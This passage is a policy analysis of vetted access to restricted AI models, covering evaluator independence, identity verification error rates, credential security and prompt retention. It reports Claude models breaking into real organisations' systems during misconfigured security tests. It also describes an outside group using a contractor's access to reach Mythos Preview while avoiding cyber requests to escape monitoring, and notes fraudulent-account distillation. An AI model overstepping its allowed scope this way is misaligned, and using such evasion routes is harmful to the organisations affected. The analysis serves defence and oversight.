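METR is unusually frank about the conflict of interest that voluntary access creates. Its *Frontier Risk Report* acknowledges that the need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. METR let participants leave without any public notice, challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Its openness is a good reason to trust them more, but a less scrupulous evaluator could make the same compromises without disclosing them.

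Financial independence is the easier part of the problem. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. Anthropic's rules require evaluators to be financially independent and forbid them to hold equity in the company they assess. But a financially independent evaluator can still need the company's permission to see anything.

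The company can also limit what an evaluator looks for. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI set the dates. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR listed these exclusions in its report, so readers at least know that nobody independent had answered those questions.

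Companies have two main replies when outsiders ask for more access. The first is about security. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and anyone who learns where a classifier is weak could leak it. METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it called near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and spent a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a stolen key to a model without safeguards would have been much worse.

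This justifies vetting evaluators and securing their access, but it is a weak reason to refuse them access. Companies can keep the model on their own servers, set accounts to expire automatically, and show the most sensitive documents only in a supervised room. METR restricts details of unreleased models to the staff directly involved, who discuss them only by codename. The British defence think tank RUSI recommended in April 2026 that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations, according to a summary by Smart Thinking (2026).

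The second reply, about trade secrets, is harder to assess. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. It said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding that information may improve safety, since faster rivals could make AI more dangerous. It also protects Anthropic's business, and readers cannot judge how much each motive mattered without seeing what Anthropic removed.

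Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who worked at OpenAI, argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that auditing suits settled standards, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can report that the accounts follow the rules, but an AI evaluator has to make a judgement, and other researchers need the evidence to tell whether it was a good one.

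Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section of its August risk report, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) changed none of their conclusions. This is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how companies use a veto, because the public may never hear about the reviews they block.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the letter was addressed to OpenAI's safety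 committees and its Mission Advisory Council.

OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds that the company did not explain more specifically what they had done.

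Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had cited how he communicated with METR as the reason, and that he got no further details. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

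The two accounts may disagree more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still tell the evaluator something that company policy forbids disclosing. OpenAI has not published the policy or described the information, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened or whether the company applied its rules fairly.

The three also warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Their warning is plausible even if OpenAI's account is correct. In August METR's investigators relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand the incident and the data. Employees who don't know which disclosure got their colleagues fired have good reason to tell the next evaluator less, even if the company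 has agreed to let the evaluator question them.

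## How well identity checks work at the application stage

A penetration tester, a virologist and an outside evaluator want a restricted model for different reasons, but the company has to ask the same three questions about each of them: whether they are a real person who is present at the application, whether they hold the job they claim, and whether they mean well.

Government laboratories have measured how often identity checks make mistakes. There is much less published evidence on how often companies are misled when they use registers and certificates to confirm an applicant's job.

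Checks of applicants' intent are hardly tested because they are harder to test than document checks. A laboratory can show a document checker a thousand real cards and a thousand fakes and count the errors, but nobody can assemble a thousand sincere biologists and a thousand who are secretly planning an attack. Malicious applicants are probably rare and hide what they want, and a company never learns what the people it refused would have done.

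The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main American rules on identity checks, and these don't cover intent either. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) cover whether applicants are who they claim to be, but not decisions about their suitability.

A record of legitimate security work can reveal little about a person's intent. In September 2026 Anthropic described a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. This person claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, they had a genuine record of security work, and Anthropic accepts bounty profiles as evidence from applicants to its cybersecurity programme.

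### From the passport photo to the work record

An online application usually starts with an identity document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a legible, undamaged government ID with a photo. It excludes photocopies, student cards, employee badges, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs such as mobile driver's licences. Excluding digital IDs is surprising because NIST accepts digital documents, and an issuer's digital signature is much harder to forge than the look of a plastic card.

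Software examines the identity document for signs of tampering and compares the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable lines. Under NIST's rules, the provider must also compare the applicant's name, date of birth and other core details with a reliable outside source, such as the issuing office's records. This step can catch a convincing fake issued in the name of a person who doesn't exist.

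The applicant may then have to take a live selfie. Liveness detection software checks whether the camera is pointed at a living person or a fake, such as a photo on a screen. Active systems require the person to do something, such as move their head, while passive systems only analyse the image. A face matcher then compares the selfie with the photo on the document. Anthropic and OpenAI use the company Persona for identity verification.

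These steps show only that the applicant is real and present. Anthropic also checks the organisation's registration details to confirm the applicant's job. NIST's assurance levels do not help with this check because they apply only to people.

A registration number shows that a company exists, but not who controls it or whether the applicant is authorised to act for it. Anthropic tells organisations to apply from an account on their own email domain if they have one, which helps connect the applicant to the company. Hidden ownership is harder to detect. Anthropic reported in September that the Chinese AI company MiniMax had used a shell company with no obvious link to itself to run a service that resold access to American models.

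In the last step, applicants provide evidence of their work. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's.

This rule is sensible, but it makes the job check depend on the identity check. A directory can confirm that a particular person holds a certificate, but only the document and the selfie can show that the applicant is that person. An impostor who gets past them is therefore also credited with that person's professional record.

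### NIST's levels of assurance

NIST defines three levels of confidence in an identity, based on the quality of the evidence and how the provider checks it. It grades evidence as fair, strong or superior. A phone account can be fair, a driver's licence is usually strong, and a passport with an electronic chip can be superior.

| Level | Evidence | Where the check happens | Attacks it is meant to limit |
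|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece, which can be fair | Online or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, use of stolen personal details |
| 2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Online or in person | Also targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents |
| 3 | Builds on level 2 and adds a biometric record, such as a face or fingerprint | In person, with a trained agent | Also advanced forgeries and more sophisticated deception |

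A passport counts as superior evidence only if the provider verifies the issuer's digital signature, and a photograph of it is at best strong evidence. A photographed ID and a matching selfie would therefore reach only level 1, unless the company added something such as a confirmed phone account.

Level 1 seems reasonable for ordinary defensive work but weak for tools that write exploits or for biology models with relaxed safeguards. Meeting every bug hunter in person would be impractical, but meeting applicants to Anthropic's Specialized Access would be much more feasible, given its small teams and long reviews.

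NIST also limits the software's error rates. A document checker may accept at most 10% of forgeries (false acceptance) and refuse at most 10% of genuine documents (false rejection). A face matcher may match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons and reject the right person at most once in 100. Online liveness detection must let through fewer than 7% of attempts to fool it.

The error limit for document checks is far looser than the one for face checks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* traces it to an earlier test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in which 12 systems examined 1,000 real and 1,000 fake state ID cards. The department then recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted the figure.

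### What the Homeland Security tests found

The department ran a larger set of tests, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, between July 2025 and January 2026. It set a minimum threshold and a tougher goal for each kind of error. It did not name the participants, but some companies later identified themselves, mostly those that had done well.

Document checks performed worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that of seven systems, five accepted too many forgeries to meet the threshold and four refused too many genuine documents. One system was more likely to accept a fake than a genuine document, since it accepted more than 10% of the fakes but refused more than 97% of the genuine documents.

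Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) describes nearly half the systems as no better than chance. Microblink sells document checks and had the best result, so it has an interest in making its competitors look bad, but the published figures show a very wide gap.

Face matching was much better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the test involved 1,632 volunteers using three models of phone. Ten of the 16 systems met every threshold and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But three systems failed to match people to their own documents more than half the time.

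Liveness results fell between the two. Three of the six active systems stopped enough fakes to meet the threshold, but only one of the 12 passive systems did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table gives results from some companies that identified themselves. The figures for Microblink, Incode and Identy.io come from Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

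| Check | Company | Fakes or impostors accepted | Genuine documents or people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Document | Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Liveness, active | Identy.io | 0% | 6% |
| Liveness, active | Idemia | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Liveness, passive | Paravision | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Face match | Paravision | Under 0.01% | Under 0.08% |
| Face match | Shufti | Under 0.01% | Under 0.68% |

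Incode's system made fewer false rejections than Microblink's but let in forgeries almost 16 times as often. A shop that wants to lose few customers might prefer Incode's system, but a company that guards a dangerous capability should usually accept more false rejections to keep out forgeries.

False rejections add up over the steps of a check. An honest applicant who went through Microblink's document check and then Paravision's liveness and matching systems would have about a 3.7% chance of being refused, assuming the errors were independent. A provider whose document and face checks only just met NIST's limits would refuse about 11% of honest applicants, not counting errors in liveness detection. Letting people try again would lower both figures.

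Extra steps in an identity check add less protection than they seem to, because each kind of attacker has to fool only some of them. A forger who puts their own photo on a card will pass the liveness check and the face match, so only the document check and the comparison with official records can catch them. Someone using another person's genuine card will pass the document check, so the face match has to stop them. Protection against a given attacker therefore depends on the error rates of the steps that attacker has to fool.

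A face matcher's headline error rate can also mislead because it usually comes from comparing random pairs of people, while an impostor would rather use the card of someone who looks similar. In the DHS tests, the median system's error rate was 11 times as high when the impostor and cardholder came from similar demographic groups. At that ratio, a system that wrongly matched 1 random impostor in 10,000 would wrongly match about 1 in 900 from a similar group. Only seven of the 16 systems kept this error acceptably low. Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000.

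The tests don't show how often Anthropic or OpenAI admits an impostor. Biometric Update doesn't name Persona among the companies, and customers can set up the same vendor's system in different ways. The results do show that good systems exist and that choosing an ordinary one is risky.

### Faked faces and documents

The liveness tests covered presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fake to the camera. NIST also warns of injection attacks, in which an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds forged images or video directly into the system. AI tools have made these forgeries more convincing and easier to obtain.

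According to NIST, every kind of remote check, including a live video call with a trained agent, is vulnerable to such attacks. Liveness detection makes them harder but doesn't stop them all. NIST requires providers to look for signs that the video did not come from a real camera and to test their detectors on known forgeries. But it sets maximum error rates only for document and face checks, not for these detectors, so a provider can meet every numerical limit and still be poor at spotting deepfakes.

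Faked documents are still hard to detect, even without injected video. Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving (gradually)* describes a 2025 academic competition on detecting faked ID cards, which found progress but continuing problems. Meeting the applicant in person prevents video injection, though a very good forged card might still fool the inspector.

### Thousands of false accounts

Anthropic's clearest experience of fraudulent sign-ups comes from distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those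 that Anthropic banned.

The accounts most often came through Anthropic's programmes for education, security research and startups. Anthropic didn't say how many used each route, but the pattern is a warning for vetted access because these programmes also gave people benefits based on who they claimed to be. Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three.

Copying continued on a larger scale. In September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic reported more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts at the peak of the campaign (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to another. The accounts may have used other routes, and Anthropic may have become better at finding them, so the growth does not show that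 the tighter checks failed.

These accounts are also weak evidence of how well document checks work. Anthropic reports that the resellers used false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, but it doesn't say how many had to show an ID. Anthropic can demand an ID when it sees signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a banned country, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

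Identity verification should work better against copying than against most other misuse, because copying on this scale takes many accounts. If every account required a document and the checker accepted 0.88% of forgeries, opening 3,500 accounts would take about 400,000 forged applications. At Incode's rate of 13.79%, it would take about 25,000. Either number should be easy to notice. Verification should do less to stop someone who wants a single exploit, because that takes only one account.

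### Why a clean record proves little

Anthropic's September review covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case, a copying case, involved Fable or Mythos models. This seems like good evidence for vetting, since Mythos is the model Anthropic reserves for approved users.

Fable's good record is almost no evidence about vetting, because anyone could open an account. Its safeguards are probably the reason for that record. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their protection weaker.

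Mythos had few users during this period, and Anthropic had picked most of them by hand. It opened the model to applicants through its three-tier cybersecurity programme only in October, after the review had ended. The record therefore provides little evidence of how well that programme screens strangers.

A clean record is also likely by chance when malicious applicants are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 applicant in 2,000 is malicious and a company admits 200 without checking any of them. There is about a 90% chance that none of the 200 is malicious. The company would need far more users or a much longer period to learn much from an absence of misuse.

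Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or new, and it could choose only from misuse it had detected. An attack by an approved user may be harder to detect than one by an unapproved user, because it can look just like the work Anthropic approved.

### A hundred thousand applicants

At the same invented rate, a programme with 100,000 applicants would have 50 malicious ones. A good check that caught 90% of them and wrongly refused 5% of honest applicants would stop 45 attackers, admit five, and refuse about 5,000 honest people.

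The check refuses nine in ten attackers, but honest applicants so outnumber attackers that more than 99% of the people it refuses are honest. Failing the check is therefore very poor evidence of bad intent, and a company that passed a list of failed applicants to its competitors would mostly harm innocent people.

Now suppose that 40 of the 50 attackers apply under their own names and have the jobs they claim. Their applications contain nothing false, so the check passes all 40. It still catches nine of the ten impostors, so 41 attackers get in, and it still refuses about 5,000 honest people.

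Buying a better check hardly changes this result:

| Attackers with real names and jobs | Attackers admitted if the check catches 90% of impostors | Attackers admitted if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None of 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 25 of 50 | 27.5 | 25.25 |
| 40 of 50 | 41 | 40.1 |

The better check cuts the number of attackers admitted by 90% if they are all impostors, but it keeps out less than one more attacker if 40 of them are who they claim to be. Nobody knows what share of attackers are impostors, and it probably varies by field. Companies that copy models rely heavily on false identities, while the users in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists.

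Whether the check is worth having also depends on how much harm one attacker could do. The check refuses about 111 honest people for each attacker it stops if all the attackers are impostors, and about 555 if only ten are. Delaying 555 biologists would be well worth it to prevent one catastrophic release of a pathogen. Delaying that many people looks harder to justify for Anthropic's Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most work on attacks.

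The example leaves out people who never apply. Someone who has handed over a passport knows the police could trace an attack to them, and this may deter a professional with a career to lose. NIST gives accountability for high-risk actions, such as changing the flow of water from a dam, as one reason to check identity. Deterrence could be a large part of what an identity check achieves, although it is very hard to measure. Identity checks would be much less of a deterrent to someone whose own government protects them.

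Fewer honest applicants would be turned away if a person reviewed the software's refusals. In this example, staff would have to review only the 5,045 or so people whom the software refused, which avoids OpenAI's objection that they cannot review every defender by hand. At half an hour each, the reviews would take about 2,500 hours, less than two people work in a year. The reviewers would also let in some of the attackers that the software had caught, so they would need training and time to review applicants well.

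### What applicants give up

People who apply for vetted access have to share some of their most sensitive records. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects facial geometry templates, measurements that can identify a face. In April 2026 Anthropic also began to require an ID and a selfie from some ordinary Claude users, so identity checks also affect people who aren't seeking special access.

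Persona holds the images, while Anthropic sets the rules for using and keeping them and can view the records when needed. Anthropic's *Identity verification* states that its contracts allow its partners to use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. That limit is useful, but it cannot keep others from stealing the data.

Using one specialist keeps passport copies off the AI companies' systems, and a specialist may protect them better. But it also puts the records of applicants to Anthropic and OpenAI in one place. Such collections attract attackers, and people whose records are stolen can replace a passport but not their face. In one of the September cases, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

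NIST's rules offer people some protection if their provider follows the rules. The provider must collect no more than it needs, get explicit consent before using biometrics, and publish how long it keeps biometric data and how it deletes it. It should also delete that data on request unless a law or policy prevents it.

A security researcher who has built a reputation under a pseudonym has to reveal their legal name to apply. Even then, that track record may not count, because Anthropic wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying. A researcher who hides their name from a hostile government has good reason not to apply.

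### People without the right papers

Some honest people are more likely to be refused than others. In the earlier DHS tests, active liveness systems wrongly rejected people aged 18 to 45 about 9% of the time and people aged 46 and over about 20% of the time. The type of phone and the state that issued the ID also affected the results.

NIST now requires that a biometric system perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for users overall. For example, if a face matcher wrongly rejects 0.6% of all users, it may wrongly reject at most 0.75% of any one group. The gap between age groups in the earlier liveness tests was much wider.

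Other people fail before any software checks their face. Anthropic's ban on temporary paper IDs excludes someone who is waiting for a replacement licence and has no passport. NIST's list of people who may need help includes those who cannot get the required documents, people with disabilities, older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and people displaced by disasters.

NIST suggests that providers offer these applicants a trusted referee, a trained person who can consider other evidence and make an exception. Providers should also offer more than one way to verify identity, such as a code sent to a confirmed postal address for someone who cannot use facial recognition. These alternatives cost money and give attackers more routes to try, so NIST requires each route to offer comparable assurance overall.

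It also matters whether refused applicants can appeal. NIST requires a complaints process that applicants can easily find. Anthropic lets people refused access to its cybersecurity programme reapply after seven days, and advises them to do so if they have stronger evidence. Reapplying doesn't help people who have no certificate to upload, though it works for those who uploaded the wrong one.

People without an employer, such as freelance testers, unpaid open-source maintainers and engineers between jobs, may have a valid passport but are more likely to struggle to document their current work. Anthropic restricts individuals to its lowest tier. This keeps impostors who cannot invent a convincing employer out of the higher tiers, but it also favours people from large institutions, even though the company knows no more about their intentions.

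Personal references could help some applicants. NIST lets a provider accept a statement from someone who knows the applicant, if that person has passed an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's. The maintainer of a well-known open-source project could similarly vouch for a contributor's work. NIST's rules for references cover only identity and personal circumstances, so an AI company would have to write its own rules for references about skill and decide what happens to the person who vouched if the applicant proves dishonest.

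## Keeping access in approved hands

Application checks cover one applicant at one moment. After approval, that person may share a login, lose a laptop, change jobs or type a password into a fake website, and someone unvetted can then use the model. An outside group gained access to Anthropic's most restricted model in much this way on the day the company announced it.

### The Mythos Preview incident

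Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 50 organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration.

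The group used Discord, a chat service, to hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's report at length, explains how the group got in. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models, which a data breach at the AI training company Mercor had revealed. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes these techniques as ordinary and well known.

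Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. Its members built simple websites with Mythos and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to Mythos before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the country's civilian networks.

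Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the company had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The trade site VKTR noted soon afterwards that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since, so the fullest account still comes from the intruders' side.

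The leak of Anthropic's model Mythos by all accounts came through a contractor that evaluated models for the company, so stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, who thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He is right that the number of people with access matters, but it doesn't explain this leak.

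The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure to govern the model. The contractor's general permission to test Anthropic's models seems to have worked for Mythos too, once the group knew the model's address. Requiring a separate permission for Mythos would probably have kept the group out.

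The group also kept its access for at least two weeks. Anthropic's statement mentions only "a report", which suggests the company may have learned of the intrusion from journalists. Building websites hid the intrusion well, because a system that looks for dangerous requests would find none. To catch such intruders, a company also has to watch for unfamiliar people, devices or locations.

### What approved organisations must do

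Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires organisations to attest to security controls, with stricter ones for the upper tiers, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

| Control | Failure it addresses | Who must have it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A fake login page captures a password and a one-time code | Upper tiers; Defense Access from 15 December 2026 |
| Short-lived keys | A thief uses a stolen key for months | All tiers |
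| Company email accounts | A former employee still has a working login | Upper tiers |
| Organisation-controlled devices | Malware on a home computer takes over a session | Upper tiers; Specialized Access adds malware protection |
| Outbound network limits | The model or its user reaches systems outside the agreed test | Upper tiers |
| Background checks | An employer gives access to someone with a relevant criminal record | Upper tiers |
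| Seat limits | Access spreads to staff who don't need it | Upper tiers |
| Data retention | Misuse is visible only across many requests | All tiers, with exemptions |
| Withdrawal of access | An approved customer breaks the rules | All tiers |

Ordinary two-step login fails if someone types their password and code into a fake page, because the attacker can pass them straight to the real site. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, tie the login to the real site's address, so a fake site gets nothing it can use.

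An API key works like a password that a customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model, and programmers sometimes publish keys in their code by accident. If a customer replaces its key every seven days, a thief who steals it at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. That is far better than months, but still a long time to have access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web describes Anthropic engineers without security training who asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning.

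From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys for Defense Access. It recommends workload identity federation, in which the customer's software proves its identity through a system the customer already uses, such as a cloud account, and gets a temporary pass. This leaves no lasting key to steal, although an attacker who controls the customer's machine may still be able to request passes. Anthropic's requirements for the upper tiers allow seven-day keys, but its developer console setup instructions for administrators already include turning keys off.

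Outbound network limits also protect outsiders from the model's own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models also lacked the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released versions, as is normal in such tests. Approved red teams work with relaxed safeguards too, so a firewall that blocks everything outside the agreed test could prevent the same accident.

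Seat limits work best when an organisation gives each team only the access it needs. In the upper tiers, administrators may add only members of the team named in the application. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access covers every user, so a small company cannot restrict it to security staff.

Anthropic can enforce some of these controls through its own software. Its developer console, for example, keeps a workspace inactive until the key settings meet the rules. But Anthropic has to take the customer's word for much of the rest, including background checks.

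These controls might have prevented part of the April incident, because a login that needs a physical key and a managed computer is harder to share with friends on Discord. But the programme's rules apply to customers, and the April group got in through one of Anthropic's own vendors.

### Thirty days of stored prompts

Some attacks are hard to recognise from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. The series is clearly an attack, even though any one prompt might look harmless or like a mistake. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be visible only across many requests.

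This is why Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, in force since 9 June 2026, applies even to most organisations that previously had an agreement to store nothing. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored prompts and answers. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

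Keeping records for thirty days may not be enough. Anthropic did not find one of the four break-ins during security tests until August 2026, though it had happened in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. If these had been a customer's records instead of Anthropic's own, the January evidence would have been deleted by early March under the 30-day rule, unless something had flagged it.

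Many customers thought even 30 days was too long. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that banks, law firms and drug companies handle information that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also cites concerns about European data protection law. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring now sits close to "potential government visibility".

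Security teams have another reason to object. Their prompts may describe flaws that nobody has fixed, sometimes in a client's systems, and a collection of such prompts would be very useful to an attacker. Deleting the prompts sooner reduces that danger but gives Anthropic less time to find misuse.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan recent activity for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials, then send any warnings to the customer's staff. No one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

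This arrangement works well against stolen logins, because the customer wants to catch the thief and can ask employees whether they made a suspicious request. It is much weaker if the customer is misusing the model. A large bank probably has compliance staff who are independent of its red team, but at a two-person testing firm, the warning may go to the person who caused it.

### Exemptions and cloud platforms

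Anthropic planned to introduce the new system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, some customers remain exempt from retention, and those in the Cyber Verification Program can use all of the program's models without retention for internal work.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with exemptions for Fable. But Anthropic has relaxed the classifiers for red teams, which leaves stored prompts as one of the main ways to catch an approved user who misuses their access. An exemption from prompt storage therefore matters most for these customers.

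Anthropic's argument for retaining records makes these exemptions hard to defend as more than a temporary measure. Anthropic argues that checking each interaction separately and then deleting it "is not sufficient", because sophisticated misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. The exempt customers may well be unusually trustworthy, but their credentials can still be stolen. Anthropic can withdraw the Fable exemptions in response to misuse, but it is less likely to find misuse without the records.

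Cloud platforms complicate monitoring further. Many organisations use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft rather than directly from Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the cloud provider holds the retained prompts. This may make it harder for Anthropic to compare a customer's activity there with activity on its own platform, or to spot a single attacker using accounts on both.

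Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention. This avoids breaking the review rule, but it also means that nobody has to store these customers' prompts.

This loss of visibility can be avoided. With Claude Platform on AWS, another way to buy the models through Amazon, Anthropic handles the retained data under the same controls as for direct customers. On Google's Agent Platform, programme members must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Anthropic also requires applicants to link their cloud accounts to an Anthropic account, so it at least knows which approved organisation is behind the traffic.

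### Stolen and resold accounts

Anthropic has confirmed that some recent misuse involved the "theft or misappropriation of enterprise customers' credentials". It gave no numbers and did not say whether any of the stolen accounts had special access. The theft of METR's key in March shows that specialists in AI risk can lose credentials too.

The public evidence on resale concerns ordinary accounts. An approved account should sell for more, because the buyer bypasses the vetting and many of the safeguards.

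Selling an approved account is risky because the company has checked the owner's identity and could trace the sale. An owner whose account is stolen takes no such risk and may not even know about the theft. Stolen accounts are therefore probably a bigger threat than sold ones, though nobody has published the figures needed to check.

### How the odds change with numbers

Leaks become hard to avoid as a scheme grows. Suppose that each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking it in a given year, whether through theft, carelessness or dishonesty. With *n* people, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

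| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Average number of leaks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 75 | 7.2% | 0.075 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 |

The first two rows match the seat limits for Specialized Access and Red Team Access. The last row represents 200 organisations with 25 users each. A leak would be unlikely at any one of those organisations but almost certain somewhere in the scheme.

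Better controls still help. If they cut each person's risk to 0.01%, the chance of at least one leak among 5,000 people falls from 99% to 39%, but that is far too high for a scheme that relies on having no leaks.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because people in one organisation share computers, administrators and suppliers. Suppose instead that each organisation has a 0.1% chance of a leak each year, and that a leak always exposes all 25 of its accounts. Each person's risk is the same as before, but the chance of at least one leak among the 200 organisations falls to 18%. The average number of exposed accounts is still five a year, because the rarer leaks are 25 times as large. A flaw at a supplier that serves all 200 organisations could expose every account at once.

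The calculation also treats everyone as equally risky and counts only the people on the list. A contractor using a personal laptop may be far more likely to leak access than a bank employee using a managed one. The April intruders got in through someone who might not have appeared on any list of Glasswing users, so a count of approved customers could have understated the risk.

Fast detection becomes more valuable as the number of approved people grows, because there are more leaks to stop. If each leak lasts two weeks, roughly the minimum in the April incident, leaks among 5,000 people lead to an average of 70 days of unauthorised use a year. Detecting each leak one day sooner removes five of those days. With only 25 people, the same improvement removes an average of 36 minutes a year, and preventing the rare leak matters more than detecting it sooner.

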